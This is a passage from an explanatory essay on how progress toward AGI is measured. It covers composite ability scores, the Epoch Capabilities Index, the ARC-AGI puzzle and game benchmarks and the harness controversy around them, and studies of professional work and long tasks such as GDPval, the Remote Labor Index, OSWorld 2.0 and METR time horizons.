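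The totals are less exact than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues specified kinds of task and gave examples rather than fixing a set of questions, so that graders can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but different graders can reach different totals. The scheme also awards only whole percentage points, so GPT-4's zero for reasoning doesn't mean it never solved an unfamiliar problem.

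The comparison with a well-educated adult is also imprecise. A score of 100 per cent requires mastery of all ten abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this means more than having a college degree. Many graduates would probably score lower, but the paper reports no scores from a sample of people to show how much lower.

Their website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Anyone who cites 57 per cent as current progress toward AGI is therefore citing the score of a model from August 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since then, and their scores for memory storage would be the most interesting.

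### An average or the weakest ability

Adding up the ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Suppose one system scores 63 per cent on every ability, while another scores 70 per cent on nine and zero on the tenth. Both average 63 per cent, but if each system were scored by its weakest ability, the first would get 63 per cent and the second zero.

| System | Scores | Average | Weakest ability |
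|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 63 on all ten | 63 | 63 |
| Uneven | 70 on nine, 0 on one | 63 | 0 |
| Uneven, improved | 90 on nine, 0 on one | 81 | 0 |
| Feeble | 20 on all ten | 20 | 20 |

Each rule gives some misleading results. The average puts the improved version of Uneven well ahead of Even, although Uneven still completely lacks one of the ten abilities. Under the weakest-ability rule, Uneven's score doesn't rise when it improves from 70 to 90 on nine abilities, and it ranks below Feeble, which does everything badly.

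Which rule is better depends on how many abilities a task requires. If every task needed just one of the ten, chosen at random, a score of zero on one ability would rule out a tenth of all tasks, and the average would be a reasonable summary. If every task needed three, the same zero would rule out 30 per cent of them, and if every task needed all ten, it would rule out everything. Real work falls between these extremes. For example, translating a letter requires little long-term memory, while managing a client for a year requires a lot.

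Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a system with a total of 90 per cent but a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for a compromise using a family of averages with an adjustable setting, *p*. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more, and for very large negative values the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculated the result for every *p* from −1 to 1 and took the mean. On an early version of the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, this method lowered GPT-4's overall score from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5's from 58 to 24 per cent.

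These lower figures depend partly on an arbitrary choice about how to treat zeros. When *p* is zero, the result is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. On the final scores, GPT-5's geometric mean is 15 per cent if its memory storage counts as a millionth of full marks and 39 per cent if it counts as a hundredth, even though a test with a few dozen questions couldn't distinguish those two memory scores.

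Fourati also notes that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning benchmark, but this is weak support because percentages from unrelated tests can match by chance. His main point does not rely on the comparison. GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4 under every rule that did not reduce both to zero, but the claim that it was more than halfway to AGI depends on the ordinary average.

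### A comparison with a sample of adults

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with a cognitive framework. Burnell and colleagues wrote that earlier schemes left out parts of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Their framework lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two faculties that combine the basic ones, problem solving and social cognition.

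Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms, and publish the ten percentages as a profile.

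Burnell and colleagues in effect set the human median as the pass mark for each of the ten faculties, rather than averaging the results. They say that a system below the median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and is likely to struggle with some real tasks.

Most people would fail that standard, because they would score below the median on at least one of the ten faculties. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The scores are related, so the real share must be higher, but it would still be less than half. Failing the standard therefore can't show that a machine lacks general intelligence unless most people lack it too, though passing would be much more impressive.

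Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, while Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to find the weaknesses that such tools can hide. An assistant that keeps good notes could therefore do well on memory under the first scheme and badly under the second. Burnell and colleagues admit that tools can spoil a test. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

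The profiles they published are for imaginary systems, and the best-designed comparison with people is planned but has not been carried out. They found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academic researchers to build more. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collected the model's published results. It found evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on others.

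### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI instead merges other people's results from 41 benchmarks into one scale, its Capabilities Index. Benchmarks saturate too quickly for any single one to cover the whole period since GPT-4. But if an old model and a newer one took the same test, and the newer one also took a harder test, the shared test makes it possible to place both models and the harder test on the same scale.

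The statistics come from school examinations, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates a capability, C, for each model and a difficulty, D, for each benchmark. A further number, *a*, describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is then

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(C − D)))

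A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer adjusts all the estimates together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
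| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

All six models are OpenAI's. Epoch AI revises the index as results come in, so figures published at different times can differ slightly. In one analysis, Epoch found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The faster growth began at roughly the same time as the arrival of models trained to reason at length. In another analysis, the rise since September 2024 was 14 points a year. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is consistent with both of these recent rates.

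A point on this scale has no meaning by itself. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have chosen any other two numbers. GPT-6 Astra isn't 33 per cent more intelligent than GPT-4, just as 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10. To help readers interpret the index, Epoch AI also gives actual test scores. A small version of GPT-5 with an index of 138.8 solved 8 per cent of the problems in a version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and another small version with an index of 142.0 solved 19 per cent.

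The index also has no fixed point for human ability, so it can't show how far the models are from reaching it. It is much better at showing whether progress has slowed, and as of September 2026 progress had not slowed.

### Why one number fits so many tests

Even if a single number predicts scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, it may not measure general intelligence. Psychologists have argued about inferring general intelligence from correlated scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He explained this by a common factor, *g*.

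The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores on different mental tests can correlate even if there is no general ability behind them. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will then share about 25 skills, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. A statistician would find a strong common factor in the scores, even though the skills are unrelated.

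There are even more reasons to expect this pattern in language models. Developers train them on much the same text with similar methods, and a company that spends more on training usually improves all of a model's abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found AI systems' abilities to be highly correlated with the amount of computation used in their basic training.

Time has a similar effect. The cameras, screens and processors of mobile phones all improved between 2005 and 2025, so a phone's year of manufacture would predict the quality of all three quite well. That would not show that phones have a general quality that makes their cameras good. Among phones from the same year, a single number would predict all three less well, because some makers spent more on the camera and others on the screen.

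Language models show a similar pattern. When Epoch looked for patterns left over after the main one, it found a second dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out as relatively good at carrying out tasks with tools and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. An obvious explanation is that companies chose to work on different things.

The choice of tests also affects the index. A benchmark is most useful to developers if a computer can mark it and current models get some of it right, and developers then work to raise their scores on it. The index probably omits abilities that are hard to test this way, probably including lasting memory. A model could gain 40 points on Epoch's scale and still remember nothing a user taught it the day before.

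The clearest sign that the index doesn't measure one general ability comes from comparing models with people. If it did, a person and a model with the same index would have roughly similar strengths. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a profile hardly any human has. Some tests that are trivial for people are hard for models, and vice versa, so the tests can't be ranked in a single order of difficulty for both.

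A model's gains in law, chemistry and programming are real whether or not a single ability lies behind all three. The index is therefore good evidence that models have gained depth in the many subjects benchmarks cover, but much weaker evidence that they have become better at learning things nobody prepared them for. To test for better learning, researchers would have to check whether the index predicts success on tasks that developers could not train models for, such as the puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmarks.

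## Tests on unfamiliar problems

A developer who knows what is on a test can prepare a system for it, and the score then measures how good the preparation was. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than the skills themselves. He also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that he hoped nobody could prepare for.

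### Buying skill

Chollet argued that developers can give a system skill at any task by building in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by supplying so much training data that the system rarely encounters anything new. He imagined a program with a table of situations in a video game and a good move for each. If a situation wasn't in the table, the program would use the move for the most similar one. With enough entries it would play superbly, but the table wouldn't help it play a different game.

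OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

This argument gives critics a better reason than stubbornness for the AI effect. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game. The same inference fails for a chess program, whose skill may come from the people who wrote it. But the argument applies equally to Chollet's own puzzles if developers find a way to prepare for them.

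### The definition in words

Chollet's formula gives a learner a score for each task and averages the scores over a chosen range of tasks:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The last three terms are based on the shortest program that does the task well enough.

- Priors are the share of that program that the learner already contains before training.
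- Experience is the share that training supplies. It includes only information that is relevant and new to the learner, but a slow learner that needs the same lesson three times pays for it three times.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share that is still missing from the untrained learner and the simplest program that gets every training example right.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a number line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both points and gave each new point the label of the nearer one would have been right.

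Suppose two learners reach the same skill on equally valuable tasks with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and both start with priors of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.6, their ratios of difficulty to priors plus experience are 0.4/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1 and 0.4/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. The second is therefore half as intelligent by this measure. A system that could do the task before training would score close to zero, however well it did.

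As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate these terms exactly. But Chollet rejected their attempt to cover every environment because he considers human intelligence specialised. People are good at finding short routes through a set of points, for example, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. He therefore wanted to compare machines with people on tasks that people can learn.

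One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that skill-acquisition efficiency is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. That seems right, since an experienced surgeon learns almost nothing from a routine operation, yet few people would say she shows no intelligence in performing it.

### A small puzzle

The ARC-AGI puzzles hold priors and experience roughly constant instead of measuring them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out the rule linking them and draw the output for a new input. The puzzles should require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after: objects, simple geometry, small numbers and the idea that some things pursue goals.

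```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
input     output     input     output     input     output
R . . .   . . . .    . . . B   . . . .    . G . .      ?
. . G G   . . R R    G G . .   B B . .    . G G .
. . G .   . . R .    G G . .   B B . .    . . . .
. . . .   . . . .    . . . .   . . . .    . . . Y
```

The intended rule is that the grey shape takes the colour of the single separate cell, which then disappears. The first example also fits "turn grey cells red", but the second rules that out. Both examples fit "paint the shape with the other colour in the top row", but this rule fails on the test grid, where the top row has no other colour. The answer is the same shape in yellow, with the bottom row empty. Yellow appears in neither example, so memorising what happened to red and blue doesn't help.

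### From 20 per cent to saturation

ARC-AGI-1 had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private. To check that people could solve them, Chollet gave them to three people with high IQs, and at least one of the three solved each puzzle. This is weak evidence of how well ordinary people would do. Solim LeGris and colleagues later tested more than 1,700 people online, who averaged 64 per cent on the harder public puzzles.

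Progress was slow at first. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 913 teams entered the first competition in 2020, and the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles. The winning program tried huge numbers of combinations of simple hand-written operations, an approach that dominated for three more years. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored zero, and four years later GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent, despite far greater investment.

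In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize to run larger competitions. The best entries that year used test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters using a puzzle's own examples before the network answers. One entry scored 53.5 per cent, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports 55.5 per cent for another. In December OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation.

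ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid but requires longer chains of reasoning. Its puzzles may combine several rules or give a shape a symbolic meaning. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept the ones that at least two people solved. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains that solvers get two attempts because some puzzles are ambiguous.

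| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
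| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The first version lasted about five years as a hard test, the second little more than one, and the third less than six months.

### Games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet listed the single right-or-wrong answer as a weakness of his puzzles, and suggested letting the solver experiment and counting how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, takes a similar approach with 135 small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

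ARC Prize compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed on the same level. If a person takes *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above the human standard. A system that needs 20 actions where a person needed 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 would get 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has taken five times as many actions as people needed, when it could earn at most 4 per cent for the level.

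Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at launch that the standard for efficiency was the second-best player on each game. A revision in April changed the standard to roughly the median player among those who finished a level, and Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25 to 0.5 per cent, presumably because the comparison was easier.

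In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto called GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent both scandalously bad, because people could beat most of the games fairly easily, and scandalously good, because GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43 per cent three months earlier. He noted that scores would reach the top by the end of the year if the trend continued, and they reached it in two months.

### Two scores for one model

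ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for Astra, one for each harness ARC Prize used to run it. With the standard harness, the model selects what to write down, and only these notes carry over to later turns. The provider's harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses a long conversation instead of dropping it.

At launch ARC Prize had refused to use harnesses for official scores, with good reason, because a harness can give a model a strategy that people worked out. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one game, which people had in effect solved for the model, but in another the model scored zero with or without it.

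In July 2026, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. With the two settings enabled, OpenAI measured a score of 38.3 per cent instead of 7.8. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, replied that a harness was unfair if someone had built it for the test or put knowledge of the test's format into it, but he accepted general settings that any customer can use.

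TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the provider's harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than its best score with the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, because the two models used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7.

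TNW's title goes too far, though. The provider's harness made a large difference, but it contains no strategy for any of the games. Astra still had to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. People use memory to learn, so letting a system keep a record of its own play doesn't give it the answer. The 99.9 per cent score is therefore reasonable evidence that the model and harness together can learn an unfamiliar game. The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing models from different companies, and it shows that Astra is less good at choosing what to write down.

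Neither score is evidence of lasting learning, because Astra carries nothing over from one game to the next. Chollet's 2019 formula makes the same simplification, treating the learner as starting afresh on each task. A model could therefore score high and still get zero for storing memories, the score Hendrycks and colleagues gave earlier models.

Within a game, however, Astra learned quickly. With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote notes on the games in its own compact notation, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to need more exploration than people even when they won.

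### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet wrote in 2019 that an ideal test would be a game nobody can practise in advance. Keeping puzzles secret prevents developers from training on them directly, but not from training on similar ones. A developer can have a model invent and solve new puzzles, check the answers by computer, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of examples. The private puzzles then contain little that is new to the model, and its skill at solving them comes from the training data.

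The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning the test or saying which colour each number stood for, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, though this doesn't show how much of its score came from practice. ARC Prize also tested a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on three quarters of the public training puzzles.

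ARC Prize designed the third version to make such practice less useful. Only 25 of the games are public, and the 110 private ones are harder and mostly use different mechanisms. ARC Prize also checked whether games were too similar by comparing programs that solve them. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the length of two separate programs.

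Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect training on similar games, since Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanisms before making a move, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Overall, it improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning considers this consistent with training on the genre, but his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

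The results are still meaningful despite Astra's practice on similar games. A child who has played many board games learns the next one faster, and people call that intelligence. But Chollet's definition counts the earlier games as priors or experience, so nobody can calculate Astra's skill-acquisition efficiency without knowing how many similar games it practised on. Outsiders don't have that number, and the action count covers only what happened after the test began.

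A few researchers limit the training data instead. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that the puzzles remain unsolved if the goal is to learn from little data. By that measure, the field has progressed much less than leaderboard scores suggest.

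### Search and a narrow format

Another way to raise a score is to try many candidate answers. The 2020 winner did this crudely, and later systems do it more cleverly. In 2025 the company Poetiq reached 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by repeatedly revising Gemini 3 Pro's answers, at about $30 a puzzle. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle. ARC Prize therefore plots every score against its cost.

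Counting actions is a further safeguard. An early public trial of ARC-AGI-3 ranked programs by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, which allowed plenty of systematic trial and error. Under the final rules, that approach scores almost nothing. A system may still consider thousands of moves internally, because ARC Prize doesn't count thinking as action, but this helps only if the system already understands the game well enough to predict what its moves will do.

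Astra was still expensive to run. Scoring 99.9 per cent on 55 games cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The expense matters to anyone who wants to use the system, but it counts less against the claim that Astra learns efficiently, because Chollet's formula measures how well a learner uses information and does not include the cost of computation.

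The last objection is that grids and simple games are a tiny part of what people learn. Chollet chose them because they need little knowledge, so a system can't succeed by having read more. But he admitted in 2019 that he had not shown that success on the test predicts success elsewhere. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that the first two versions gave an early sign of the reasoning models that transformed programming. The third version's record supports the test less well. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics when the model was scoring 7.8 per cent on this version. Evidently a system can do very advanced work and still fail at games that ordinary people learn in minutes, so the score measures something real but is a poor guide to what else the system can do.

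### What ARC Prize and Chollet conclude

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It calls Astra's results meaningful progress toward generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect, whereas much of life is open-ended.

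This is consistent, but it means the tests can only reveal what machines still lack. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether systems can improve themselves. Most people would find those very hard, so a fourth version built on them would no longer measure the gap the series was designed for.

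Chollet's opinion of language models has changed considerably. In 2019 he compared neural networks to the look-up table for video games, though he allowed that methods derived from them might one day generalise better. According to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, in 2024 he called language models a dead end on the way to AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. By the spring of 2026, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which names him as the benchmark's designer, credited reasoning models with some real ability to adapt, but maintained that they reason well only about subjects they know and that highly efficient adaptation was "still well outside our reach". In September he reviewed ARC Prize's article on Astra, which calls the model a step change.

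Afifi-Sabet still attributes to him a "steadfast belief" that language models will not bring AGI closer, which is hard to reconcile with that article. A narrower version of his old view remains true. Models trained only to predict text still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in 2026, seven years after he published it, and high scores came only after developers trained models to reason before answering.

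## Performance in paid work, research and long tasks

A system could win every game in ARC-AGI-3 and still be unable to do a job, because the games require little knowledge. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, who had complained ten years earlier about the field's turn to specialised programs, proposed testing directly whether machines could do people's jobs.

### The employment test

Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which a machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers could then measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", he wrote in a passage that the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes. If a machine went from doing one job in fifty to two in fifty, this fraction would double, even though the machine would still fail a pass-or-fail test.

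The fraction could also rise without any progress toward general intelligence, because a thousand specialised programs might do a thousand jobs between them. In the same article, Nilsson therefore argued for a single system that people could teach to do any job, much like Turing's child machine. On this view, the measure that matters is how many jobs one machine could learn to do acceptably.

Nilsson's employment test sets a high standard. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) rates the test as even more demanding than Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university, attend classes and earn a degree.

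OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles Nilsson's test with a pass mark of 50 per cent, but the results can differ. A machine that does 60 jobs out of 100 acceptably scores 60 per cent on Nilsson's measure, but it may fall short of OpenAI's definition because those jobs produce less than half of the economy's value, or because it does them no better than people. The charter does not list the work or specify who should judge it.

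OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly added a financial condition to the definition of AGI, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. The systems must be able to earn early investors around $100 billion. This condition measures commercial success, so a very popular narrow product could meet it, while a general system that its owner gave away would not. OpenAI now seems less attached to the term, since heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles focus less on AGI than its 2018 charter did.

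### Samples of professional work

Researchers test machines on paid work by collecting samples of work that professionals have done and comparing a machine's attempt at each task with the original.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, compared work by models and professionals in 44 occupations. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American output and chose the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each, except in retail trade, which supplied only four. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each of which would take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabelled work by people and models on 220 of the tasks, usually spending more than an hour on each comparison.

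Graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's 47.6 per cent of the time. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was best at accuracy. OpenAI later reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2, which it released in December 2025. Graders agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time, so some of these ratings reflect personal preference.

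GPT-5.2 did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, scoring 2.5 per cent. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the index from 240 complete projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. A typical one took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

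The difference comes largely from the kind of work tested. GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which resemble language models' training data. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately included more design, audio and video, because software, research and writing are only part of what freelancers sell. A model can therefore be close to professional standard on one large sample of office work and score near zero on another.

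When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5 per cent of its projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. Some of this increase may come from a more generous setup. The first systems had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work until it improved. But Opus 4.8 had the same setup except for a smaller budget of $50, and completed about half as many projects as Fable 5, so the model probably matters a great deal too.

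One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this. An AI judge tested by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as the human judges did.

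### Where long tasks go wrong

Finished work can be poor because the machine lacks a skill or because it makes one mistake among many correct steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) helps separate these causes by giving partial credit. It has 108 workflows on a simulated office computer, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the system has to submit an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through e-mail and a bank account, and notice a new message that changes what it has to do. It also has to ask the user about an inconsistency that the files can't resolve.

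Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 per cent of the workflows but earned 54.8 per cent of the available partial credit. It could use the applications well enough, but like the other systems tested, it tended to forget instructions, miss information that arrived midway, guess when it should have asked, and fail to check its work. The systems spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors.

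A workflow has about 27 scored checkpoints on average. If a system passes each one 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the workflow 25 per cent of the time (0.95²⁷). If it passes each one 98 per cent of the time, it completes the workflow 58 per cent of the time. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can more than double the number of completed workflows.

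In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on the same benchmark, as the AGI Society notes. The comparable score for Opus 4.8 is 20.6 per cent if OpenAI's figure counts only completed workflows, or 54.8 per cent if it includes partial credit. Either way, it is a large gain in about three months, though the figure comes from the model's developer.

Other long tasks are still difficult for the newest models. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional workflows from 55 sub-industries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score, 45.9 per cent, and Astra scores 42.6 per cent. Models from four companies are within a few points, which suggests that the remaining difficulties are not specific to one company's methods.

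### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Most of its tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR times skilled people on the tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

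p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is *h*, the task length at which its chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from one minute to two.

If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6, its chance of success is about 80 per cent on a task that takes a person 12 minutes and about 20 per cent on one that takes five hours. A 60-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model is reliable on hour-long tasks. The horizon is measured in the time a person would need, and the model itself may finish in a few minutes.

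| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent but hardly affects the trend. The horizon grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or nearly six doublings in 29 months. METR's January analysis found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are closer to four months.

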